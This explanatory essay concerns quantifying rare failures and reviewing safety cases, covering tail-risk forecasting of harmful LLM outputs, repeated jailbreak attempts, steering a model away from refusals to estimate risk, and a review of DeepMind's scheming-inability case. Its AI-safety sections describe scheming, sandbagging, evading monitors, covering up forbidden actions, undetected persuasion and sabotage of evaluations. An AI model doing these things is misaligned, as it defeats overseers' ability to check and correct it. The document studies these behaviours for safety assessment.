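An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost as many tests as the rule requires, and a more doubtful one needs more. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident needs about a quarter as many, which is a useful saving for a modest claim. For Butler and Finelli's aircraft system, it would cut more than three million years of testing to about 850,000. An assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no tests, because the prior already contains the conclusion.

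So the argument depends on where θ comes from. Engineers may have good reason to be 90 percent confident that a short shutdown program contains no faults, but nobody has comparable grounds for that confidence in a large language model. Setting ε to zero isn't credible for a language model either, because a model that almost always refuses a harmful request will often comply eventually if someone keeps asking.

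### Forecasting the worst queries

That tendency to comply occasionally also gives developers something to measure before a failure appears in ordinary testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict how a model will respond to the worst of up to 100,000 queries after testing 1,000 or fewer. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails to produce the behaviour once may still produce it one time in 10,000.
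2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep only the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line to them: ln S = aψ + c, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The support for this line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and for the shape called Gumbel, the relation is close to a straight line.
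5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

The risk from the worst query can grow quickly with the number of queries, as these invented figures show. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 1.2 million answers, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 22,000. If p is the worst query's probability of producing the behaviour, the straight line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about once in 1,300 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 160.

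Jones and colleagues use such a forecast to calculate how often queries will exceed a chosen danger level. They also calculate the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour, which can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

The main tests used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast predicted the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a line fitted to between 100 and 1,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If the average error and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. That's a serious weakness in a safety case, where the developer gets one forecast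 and can't tell whether it is one of the large misses.

The tail method underestimated the danger less often than the baseline did, in 34 percent of cases compared with 72 percent. When predicting how many queries would exceed a danger level, it was typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the baseline was off by a factor of several thousand.

Most of these tests measured the probability of a single harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it leaves out the many other wordings a model could use to give the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, varying the model's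 instructions, and the forecasts again beat the baseline.

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and people may use it in new ways. They never tested a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, because checking one would require generating millions or billions of queries. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries and call this "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. But extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance they tested, with a line fitted to ten points. Curves A and B for the harmful-request monitor diverged over a much shorter distance.

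### Many attempts at one request

A determined attacker can also send the same request again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Researchers average pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, over many requests. This average is harder to predict because the chance of success per attempt varies so much between requests.

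The common shortcut is to plot the first few values on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain that this often fails because the points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and because the early slope may differ from the later one. Sometimes the line predicts a success rate above 100 percent.

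They instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes and attempts for each request. They also spend more of the budget on requests with few successes, because after ten failures an impossible request looks the same as one that works once in a thousand tries, and only the second matters at large k.

Kazdan and colleagues tested this on records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 problems from programming, mathematics and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They fitted their model to a small part of the data and predicted success rates for up to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were closer to the recorded results than those of earlier methods, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large.

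The improvement was larger in a simulated test with 64 problems. With 256 attempts in total, the new method's typical error at k = 1,000 was about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 17 points for an earlier method. But the simulation spread the problems' difficulties evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, as the new method assumes. The results on real data are therefore better evidence.

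The formula also treats each attempt as independent of the others, so an attacker who reads the refusal and changes the wording will probably do better than it predicts. Kazdan and colleagues recorded 10,000 attempts per problem, so they could not measure success rates below one in 10,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to worry about much rarer events.

### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

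Developers can measure rarer failures by studying a version of the model that fails more often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

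| Model | Single most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. Even if every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would label at least one answer "harmful" for 63 percent of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

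Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They added a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse, and sampled answers from this less safe version. They then gave each harmful answer a weight, depending on how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated risk = (1/k) · Σ hᵢ · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

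Here k is the number of sampled answers, and hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of xᵢ under the original model, and Q is its probability under the less safe one. If half the sampled answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated risk is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

The estimate becomes erratic if the two models differ too much, because a few answers with huge weights dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models, or let the less safe one write only the first few words. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

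There was no good way to check the method's smallest estimates. At a true risk of one in 10,000, even 10,000 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer more than a third of the time. Yet for one request, the method estimated Phi-4's risk at 5 in a trillion. The method also relies on a less safe, altered version of the model failing in the same ways as the original. If the altered model rarely writes the original's usual harmful answer, most samples will miss it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

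Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated risk for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. A developer therefore can't treat one wording as representative of a request, and rewordings may be less alike as test cases than they appear.

They then used the estimates for 30 percent of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. This was an easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions on both sides. Holding out whole requests or topics would have shown more about how well the method works on new ones.

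The method needs access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. Eshra and colleagues developed RareTrap, an alternative for outsiders who can only send prompts and read answers. It generates a set of prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and searches nearby prompts for worse results. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, three rounds reach the worst thousandth. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated the probability of excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

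RareTrap can calculate these probabilities because it draws its prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues found that the results depended substantially on that distribution, and they warn against reading them as failure rates in real use. The probabilities are better suited to comparing two models under the same conditions.

### Harms that no test looked for

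All these methods require someone to define the failure first. Angell and colleagues needed a judge that could recognise harmful answers, and Jones and colleagues needed to know which substances to ask about. If nobody thought to test whether a model with access to a company's files would delete them, the developer has no trials of that behaviour. The formula 3/n then gives no limit because n is zero, and a curve fitted to other failures can't give one either.

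At Hunterston B, for example, better statistics could have improved EDF's prediction for the bricks that cracked in the expected way, but no amount of data on those bricks would have given a rate for the induced cracks.

Testers can estimate how likely the next failure they find is to be a new type. Suppose a red team finds 200 failures and sorts them into 30 types, 12 of which appeared only once. The standard Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 12/200, or 6 percent. It doesn't show what the missing types are or how harmful they are, and it applies only if the team keeps searching in the same way. If the team never gives the model access to files, the estimate leaves out every failure that requires file access. To find those failures, someone has to list what could go wrong in the new setting, as nuclear engineers do when they identify and rank the physical phenomena that could affect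 a reactor's safety.

### Not found and not there

Even when testers look for the right thing, they can miss it. Engineers who inspect metal describe this with a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. One common form is:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀/a)^k)

where a is the size of the flaw, a₅₀ is the size that inspectors find half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the pump firm's ultrasonic test has an a₅₀ of 2 millimetres and a k of 3.17. It then finds 10 percent of cracks 1 millimetre deep, 50 percent at 2 millimetres, 90 percent at 4 and almost 99 percent at 8. The firm's detection limit of 4 millimetres is therefore a choice about how many misses to accept. One crack in ten at that depth would still pass the inspection.

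To measure the curve, engineers give inspectors pieces of metal with flaws of known size. If an inspector finds all of 29 cracks that are 4 millimetres deep, the firm can claim a detection rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, because an inspector with a lower rate would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time. This is the 3/n rule again, applied to missed cracks. If the inspector misses one crack, the firm needs a test with 46 cracks to make the same claim.

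The result holds only for similar metal and working conditions. At Indian Point 2, deposits made the signals noisy, so a curve measured on clean tubes would have given false confidence.

A set of test queries has a detection curve too, with the failure rate in place of crack depth. For 10,000 independent queries and a perfect grader, it looks like this:

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
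|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

If the grader recognises only half the failures, each rate in the left column has to double to give the same chance of detection. The limit for a clean run then rises from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

Developers rarely have a detection curve for dangerous abilities. They could start to build one by training models to have a known ability that appears only under certain conditions, then asking evaluators who don't know the details to find it. If the evaluators found it in 12 of 20 models, the estimated detection rate would be roughly 60 percent. But a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training, just as a notch cut in a workshop may produce a different probe signal from a corrosion crack.

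Even a rough estimate of how often an evaluation detects an ability that is present helps a reviewer interpret a clean result. Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the evaluation would detect it 60 percent of the time if it were present. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability falls only to about 15 percent. If the evaluation would detect it 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent. When a safety case reports only that evaluators found nothing, the reviewer cannot tell which of these situations applies.

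## Independent review of an extrapolated claim

When tests can't settle a safety claim, someone still has to decide whether to believe it. An independent reviewer examines the whole argument, including parts the developer took for granted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review of a published AI safety case. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had devised with John Rushby.

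Under Assurance 2.0, no credible doubt that could change the conclusion should remain by the end. The reviewer therefore looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. For the 120-kilowatt pump, a measured bearing temperature of 126 °C would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim that the bearing stays cool enough. The possibility that the line bends above 50 kilowatts is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for thinking the pump is safe without showing that it is unsafe. Extrapolated claims mostly face undercutting defeaters, since nobody has yet made the measurement that could contradict them.

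A developer can answer a defeater by providing new evidence or narrowing the claim. The pump firm could build an 80-kilowatt pump and measure it, or ask for approval only up to 60 kilowatts. If some doubt remains, the safety case is incomplete until the developer estimates the risk and explains why it is acceptable.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind published its safety case in May 2025. It concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had good goals, which would be much harder. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were. The argument has two steps:

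1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing facts about its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it, and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind's evidence was the model's performance on proxy tasks, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.

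If both steps are correct, the conclusion follows, because the model lacks an ability it needs. But if either ability is enough by itself, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Some had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. Barrett and colleagues report no reply from DeepMind to their criticisms. They praised the company for publishing its evaluations and for setting out its argument more clearly than most developers do.

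The reviewers began with the scope. DeepMind's headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text discussed only harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

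The description of the system was also incomplete. The reviewers drew up their own model of it with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's evaluations had mainly tested one component, the language model.

### The link between stealth and harm

DeepMind's first step was to argue that companies have historically been able to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them, so an AI model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to succeed. DeepMind labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

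A change to an important system can cause serious harm without any stealth, as two accidents show. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, a coding error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to the system made the change, and the usual controls failed to stop it.

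CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need to avoid suspicion over many months. But a saboteur who needs only one harmful change to pass review, and doesn't mind being discovered afterwards, may need little stealth, which undermines DeepMind's premise even for scheming.

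A model's surroundings can also supply some of the knowledge or abilities it lacks. Its instructions may describe how people monitor it, and its memory may store facts from earlier tasks, so a model that fails a test of situational awareness could do better once it is in use. Software that lets the model work in many small steps could allow actions that look harmless individually to cause damage together.

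DeepMind also cited two works to show that experts agree severe harm requires situational awareness. According to Barrett and colleagues, one of those works also describes alignment failures that don't require such awareness.

### Weighing the test results

To judge a piece of evidence, a reviewer can ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

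The evaluation in the earlier example misses a dangerous ability 40 percent of the time. If it has no false alarms, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. At a detection rate of 95 percent, the ratio would be 20.

The reviewers graded DeepMind's evidence in words, from strong support to evidence against. They did not publish such ratios because the probabilities would have been too subjective and many of the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The two reviewers who did the grading thought the exercise was valuable but did not find the grades directly useful.

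The number of tasks made the evidence look broader than it was. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks checked whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Among the stealth tasks, most of the support came from those that involved covering up a forbidden action or evading a monitor. In another stealth task, the models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time, which is little evidence that they are harmless.

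A model may also score poorly because it is bad at using tools, even if it knows about its situation, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible and did not rule it out. Skill at stealth would help a model hide that skill, so a low score on these tasks is weaker evidence of inability than a low score in arithmetic.

### Building the opposing case

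The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the model would cause harm. In one, the reviewers argued that the evaluations could not establish that the model lacked dangerous abilities. In another, they challenged the reliance on human oversight, because an AI model can produce more work than people can check, and people who are tired may approve it too readily.

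The remaining counter-case was that DeepMind had tested the product but given no evidence about the organisation behind it. For example, a developer that updates its models without strict change control cannot assume that results for one version apply to the next. A model used to write evaluation software could also damage the tests meant to check it. Better scores on the same tasks would not answer these arguments, so a safety case needs a wider range of evidence.

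Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's analysis, because omissions are harder to notice after adopting someone else's list of risks. Barrett and colleagues each wrote down their doubts after a first reading, and those notes already included many of the problems they later analysed. If they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information.

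### How long the claim should last

DeepMind expected its safety case to apply to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that this limit was informal and not tied to any measurement. Meanwhile, DeepMind would be trying to make its models better at planning, understanding people and using information about their surroundings. These abilities make a model more useful but weaken the argument that it can't scheme.

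The reviewers said that a safety case in use should define at least:

- **re-evaluation triggers**, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats
- **monitoring and feedback**, so that strange behaviour, near misses and changes in test scores lead the developer to reconsider its list of hazards and the remaining risk
- **validity boundaries**, which state the model version, the setting and the capability levels beyond which the safety case no longer holds.

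For DeepMind, a validity boundary might cover one version of Gemini with no memory between sessions, used by named teams, for as long as the model keeps failing specified awareness tasks. If someone added memory, the safety case would lapse immediately, even a week after approval. A calendar limit would still be useful for changes nobody noticed.

Timing is a problem for outside reviewers too. If a safety case is meant to last four months and the review takes three, only a month remains to use the result. This review came out in April 2026, about eleven months after the safety case, too late to affect the original decision. Assessors embedded in the company could start earlier and see more, but they would need to keep their independence.

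### Pricing the risk of relying on a model

Reviewers often have to compare a model with the alternatives, which carry risks of their own. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, calculate the expected cost of each option. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British principle for deciding how much risk reduction is enough. For a limited number of situations and outputs, their formula is:

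R = Σₛ Σₒ P(s) · P(o | s) · C(s, o)

Here s is the true situation and o is the model's output. P(s) is how often the situation occurs, P(o | s) is how often the model then gives that output, and C(s, o) is the loss from what people do as a result. The option with the lowest R has the lowest expected loss.

Their example is a program that checks X-ray images of welds for cracks, porosity (small holes in the metal) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't fill the joint. The program classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. It classified two cracked welds and seven porous ones as sound, but none of the 60 with lack of penetration.

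The researchers compared three options. An inspector could examine every image at £350 each, or the program could decide alone. In the hybrid option, the inspector would examine only the images in which the program reported a crack or lack of penetration. The table gives the expected cost per image, including inspections, repairs and later failures.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Program alone | Hybrid |
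|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector catches some of the program's false alarms. For defective welds, the inspector alone is cheapest. The hybrid does badly on these because nobody rechecks the images that the program passes, where the most expensive mistakes occur.

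The best choice therefore depends on how many welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5 percent of welds are sound, and the inspector is cheapest below that. The program alone is never cheapest for that mix. If every defect is a crack, the hybrid is cheapest only when more than 87.2 percent of welds are sound.

The calculation also accounts for mistakes nobody has seen. The program missed none of the 60 welds with lack of penetration, but under the statistical model it still has about a 1.6 percent chance of passing the next one as sound. A failure is assumed to cost about £97,500 on average, so this possibility adds roughly £1,500 per weld.

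More testing is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. For 100 images showing lack of penetration, Di Francesco and colleagues valued perfect knowledge of the program's reliability at £5,107. For sound welds, they expected no benefit, since better knowledge was unlikely to change the decision. They would stop testing when the cost exceeds the expected benefit. Standard 00-56 is stricter, allowing testing to stop only when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

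These results assume particular costs and an inspector who never makes mistakes. A realistic inspector would miss some defects, which would make the program look better by comparison. The calculation also assumes that future images resemble the 246 in the test. If a factory switched to thicker steel, the error rates might change, and the formula would still give a precise cost based on the old rates.

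Frontier AI developers have a harder problem because they have no set of 60 known schemers on which to measure an evaluation's error rate. They can still calculate how low the risk must be to justify a release. Suppose delaying the release costs £10 million and a hidden dangerous ability would cause £100 billion in harm. Releasing now then makes sense only if the chance of that harm is below one in 10,000. The reviewer can then ask whether any of the evidence supports a probability that low.

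### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may give too much weight to evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects", meaning their effects on how people reason. According to Feakins and colleagues, he would rather developers focused on collecting evidence.

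The loss of Nimrod XV230 is a strong example of the danger. The patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died (Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*). Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), strongly criticised the safety case, which took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption was also an extrapolation, from the record of a younger aircraft that the air force had flown less hard.

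BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the Nimrod safety case with a Ministry of Defence team. They had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Appointing an outsider was not enough. To counter confirmation bias, Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. They also recommend that developers give reviewers the evidence they need and answer their challenges. The approver also has to be willing to refuse approval.

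Their review is some evidence that independent challenge helps. They listed 20 defeaters in DeepMind's argument. DeepMind's researchers had already noted ten of them but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers found more problems and treated the unanswered ones as reasons not to rely on the safety case. But this was a single review, partly by someone who had helped invent the method, and it did not test whether another team inside DeepMind would have found as much.

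Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", which would be shorter, easier to understand and written in-house. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009). But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that AI reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case, because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. This objection is weak because the counter-cases in the DeepMind review show that a separate argument against safety can be useful whatever its original purpose.

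### Can AI developers make a strong enough case?

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases written to justify a finished product. They recommend starting the safety case when development starts, which would collect the evidence he asks for. Under this approach, the developer lists the hazards, removes or reduces them, and names someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The team can still change the design when it finds a problem, whereas a team writing its safety case just before release has a strong reason to explain the problem away.

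The York authors also complain that AI safety cases are unclear about what counts as a hazard, such as whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars. A developer that counts only catastrophes may ignore smaller failures with the same cause. The York authors sketch an alternative that covers deceptive models and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Its evidence comes from published research rather than from one real system, so the sketch illustrates the structure but doesn't show that a developer could complete it.

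Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies could complete a safety case for very powerful systems if progress is fast. Suppose a company must keep the chance of catastrophe below 0.25 percent, and its best tests still leave a 3 percent chance that the model is scheming. Its other safeguards would have to prevent catastrophe in at least eleven out of twelve cases where the model schemes, even if scheming were the only source of risk. The company would also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments. A pause long enough to solve these problems could leave the company far behind its competitors, so it might go ahead without a convincing safety case. On this view, researchers should put more effort into measuring risk and finding evidence of danger that would persuade others to act.

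This pessimism depends on rapid progress and weak regulation. If governments made every leading company wait for a convincing safety case, each would lose much less by waiting. Developers can also make narrower claims in the meantime, for example that one version of a model is safe for certain tasks as long as people approve its actions. A reviewer could check much more of that claim directly, but the developer would have to keep checking that people were still approving the actions.

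## Checking predictions against data collected after approval

Once a system is in use, it produces measurements that the approver didn't have. Comparing them with the safety case is useful only if the developer wrote down its predictions precisely enough for the data to show them wrong. At approval, the developer should record the predicted value and interval, how and when someone will take the measurement, and how large a discrepancy will require action. It should also specify the action then, because people choosing one after a bad result have reasons to choose a mild one.

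The pump firm could have recorded its prediction of 92 °C at 120 kilowatts, with an interval of 85 to 99 °C, and agreed to stop the pump at any reading above 99 °C. The first full-power reading was 112 °C, so the firm would have stopped the pump. Without such a rule, someone could justify running the pump by blaming the thermometer or pointing out that 112 °C is still 13 degrees below the danger point.

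The firm also has to record the operating conditions. Suppose the customer runs the pump at only 100 kilowatts for the first month, and the bearing reaches 92 °C. The formula gives 80 °C for that load, so it is 12 degrees too low, even though the measurement matches the safety case's figure for a higher load. The analyst should put the actual conditions into the original model, without refitting it, and compare the result with the measurement.

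### Radiation damage in reactor vessels

Nuclear operators have checked predictions this way for decades on the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core. The steel becomes brittle below a certain temperature, and neutrons from the core gradually raise that temperature. If a badly embrittled vessel cooled while under high pressure, it could crack suddenly, and the emergency cooling systems are not designed to cope with that. Operators must therefore keep the vessel above a minimum temperature at each pressure, and the minimum rises as the steel ages.

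The US method for predicting the change comes from NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.99, Revision 2:

adjusted temperature = initial temperature + shift + margin

shift = CF · f^(0.28 − 0.10 · log f)

margin = 2 · √(σ_I² + σ_Δ²)

Here f is the dose of fast neutrons, in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, and log is base 10. CF is a chemistry factor that the engineer looks up in a table using the steel's copper and nickel content. σ_I is the uncertainty in the initial temperature. σ_Δ is the typical scatter of measured shifts around the curve, which is 28 °F for welds and 17 °F for base metal (the plates and forgings that the welds join).

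A plate with 0.14 percent copper and 0.60 percent nickel has a CF of 100 °F, so the curve gives these shifts:

| Dose f | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 °F |
| 3 | 129 °F |
| 6 | 144 °F |
| 10 | 151 °F |

If the initial temperature was 20 °F, with negligible error, the margin is 34 °F and the adjusted temperature at a dose of 6 is 198 °F. The margin allows for scatter around the curve, but not for error in the curve's shape. The curve flattens steadily and peaks at a dose of 25. Beyond that dose it falls, which would mean that more radiation makes the steel less brittle.

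The curve was fitted to 177 measurements, all the relevant data available at the time, according to the NRC staff report *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022). Rudland and colleagues add that the curve's developers had too little data at high doses and probably did not expect anyone to use it at those doses. In 1991, NRC also wrote the curve into its rule on thermal shock, the sudden cooling of a vessel under pressure. Earlier predictions had been up to 60 °F too low for some vessels.

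#### Samples that age faster than the vessel

Operators check the curve with surveillance capsules, which hold samples of the vessel's own steel inside the reactor. Most capsules sit closer to the core than the wall, so they receive neutrons faster. The ratio of the two rates is the lead factor. If it is 3, a capsule removed after 10 years has received the dose the wall will reach after 30. A laboratory then breaks the samples with a swinging hammer at a range of temperatures and measures how far the transition temperature has moved.

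When the capsules in a reactor receive neutrons faster than the vessel wall, the operator can use them to see the vessel's future condition 20 years early, while there is still time to change how the plant is run. Few industries have such a good check. It doesn't work in many boiling-water reactors, because their capsules receive neutrons more slowly than the wall.

By 2019, the NRC could compare the curve with 1,878 measurements from 13 countries, more than ten times the number used in the original fit. The curve started to underpredict the shift at a dose of about 3, and the error became statistically significant at 6. This was clear for base metal, but there were too few weld measurements to tell. About 19 percent of all the measurements fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with the expected 5 percent or so. The scatter in the new data was about 20 percent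 larger than the value in the guide, but if the errors were normally distributed, this alone would put only about 10 percent of measurements that far from the prediction. The rest must come from bias or unusually large errors.

The curve becomes inaccurate at doses that many reactors are expected to reach. Rudland and colleagues expect 60 percent of operating US pressurised-water reactors to exceed a dose of 3 within 80 years of operation, and 25 percent to exceed 6.

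#### Why the plants' own samples gave little warning

Under the guide, an operator with two or more credible sets of capsule data may use them to adjust the prediction for its own vessel, but only by changing the chemistry factor, which moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Rudland and colleagues illustrate the problem by adding invented high-dose results to one plant's real data. The adjusted curve still missed some of the invented points by more than 56 °F. Scatter that large makes the data "noncredible" under the guide, so the operator would return to the general curve, which was even further off. The rule is meant to exclude bad measurements, but it could also exclude measurements that show the curve is wrong.

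Early agreement with a prediction can also mislead. At some plants, low-dose samples matched the curve or showed less damage than it predicted. Rudland and colleagues estimate that operators of these plants could understate the shift by up to 180 °F if they assume this will continue.

Operators have also postponed the tests that would settle the question. The surveillance rules still rely on a 1982 standard written for plants that would run for 40 years, and some plants now have permission to run for 80. One plant's operator has repeatedly delayed removing a capsule meant to represent 40 years of operation and now plans to use it to cover 80. The plant's most heavily exposed sample so far represents about 25 years. A capsule has to stay in the reactor longer to reach an 80-year dose, but the operator learns nothing from it in the meantime. The standard also allows an operator to remove the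 last capsule and never test it. Since 1997, NRC staff have only had to verify that a schedule change conforms to the standard.

#### What the NRC did

The staff recalculated the temperatures for 21 reactors, mostly ones with high doses, using a newer curve. For the material that limits how a plant can operate, the adjusted temperature rose by up to about 60 °F in base metal and 40 °F in welds. An error of 60 °F would exceed the 34-degree margin in the example above.

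The risk of a broken vessel still looked low. The estimated frequency of thermal shock cracking through the vessel wall was less than a tenth of the limit of one in a million per year. The staff had high confidence that operating plants were safe, but warned that a faulty curve combined with missing samples would eventually undermine it. They could not rule out a higher risk at individual plants, especially those with only low-dose data.

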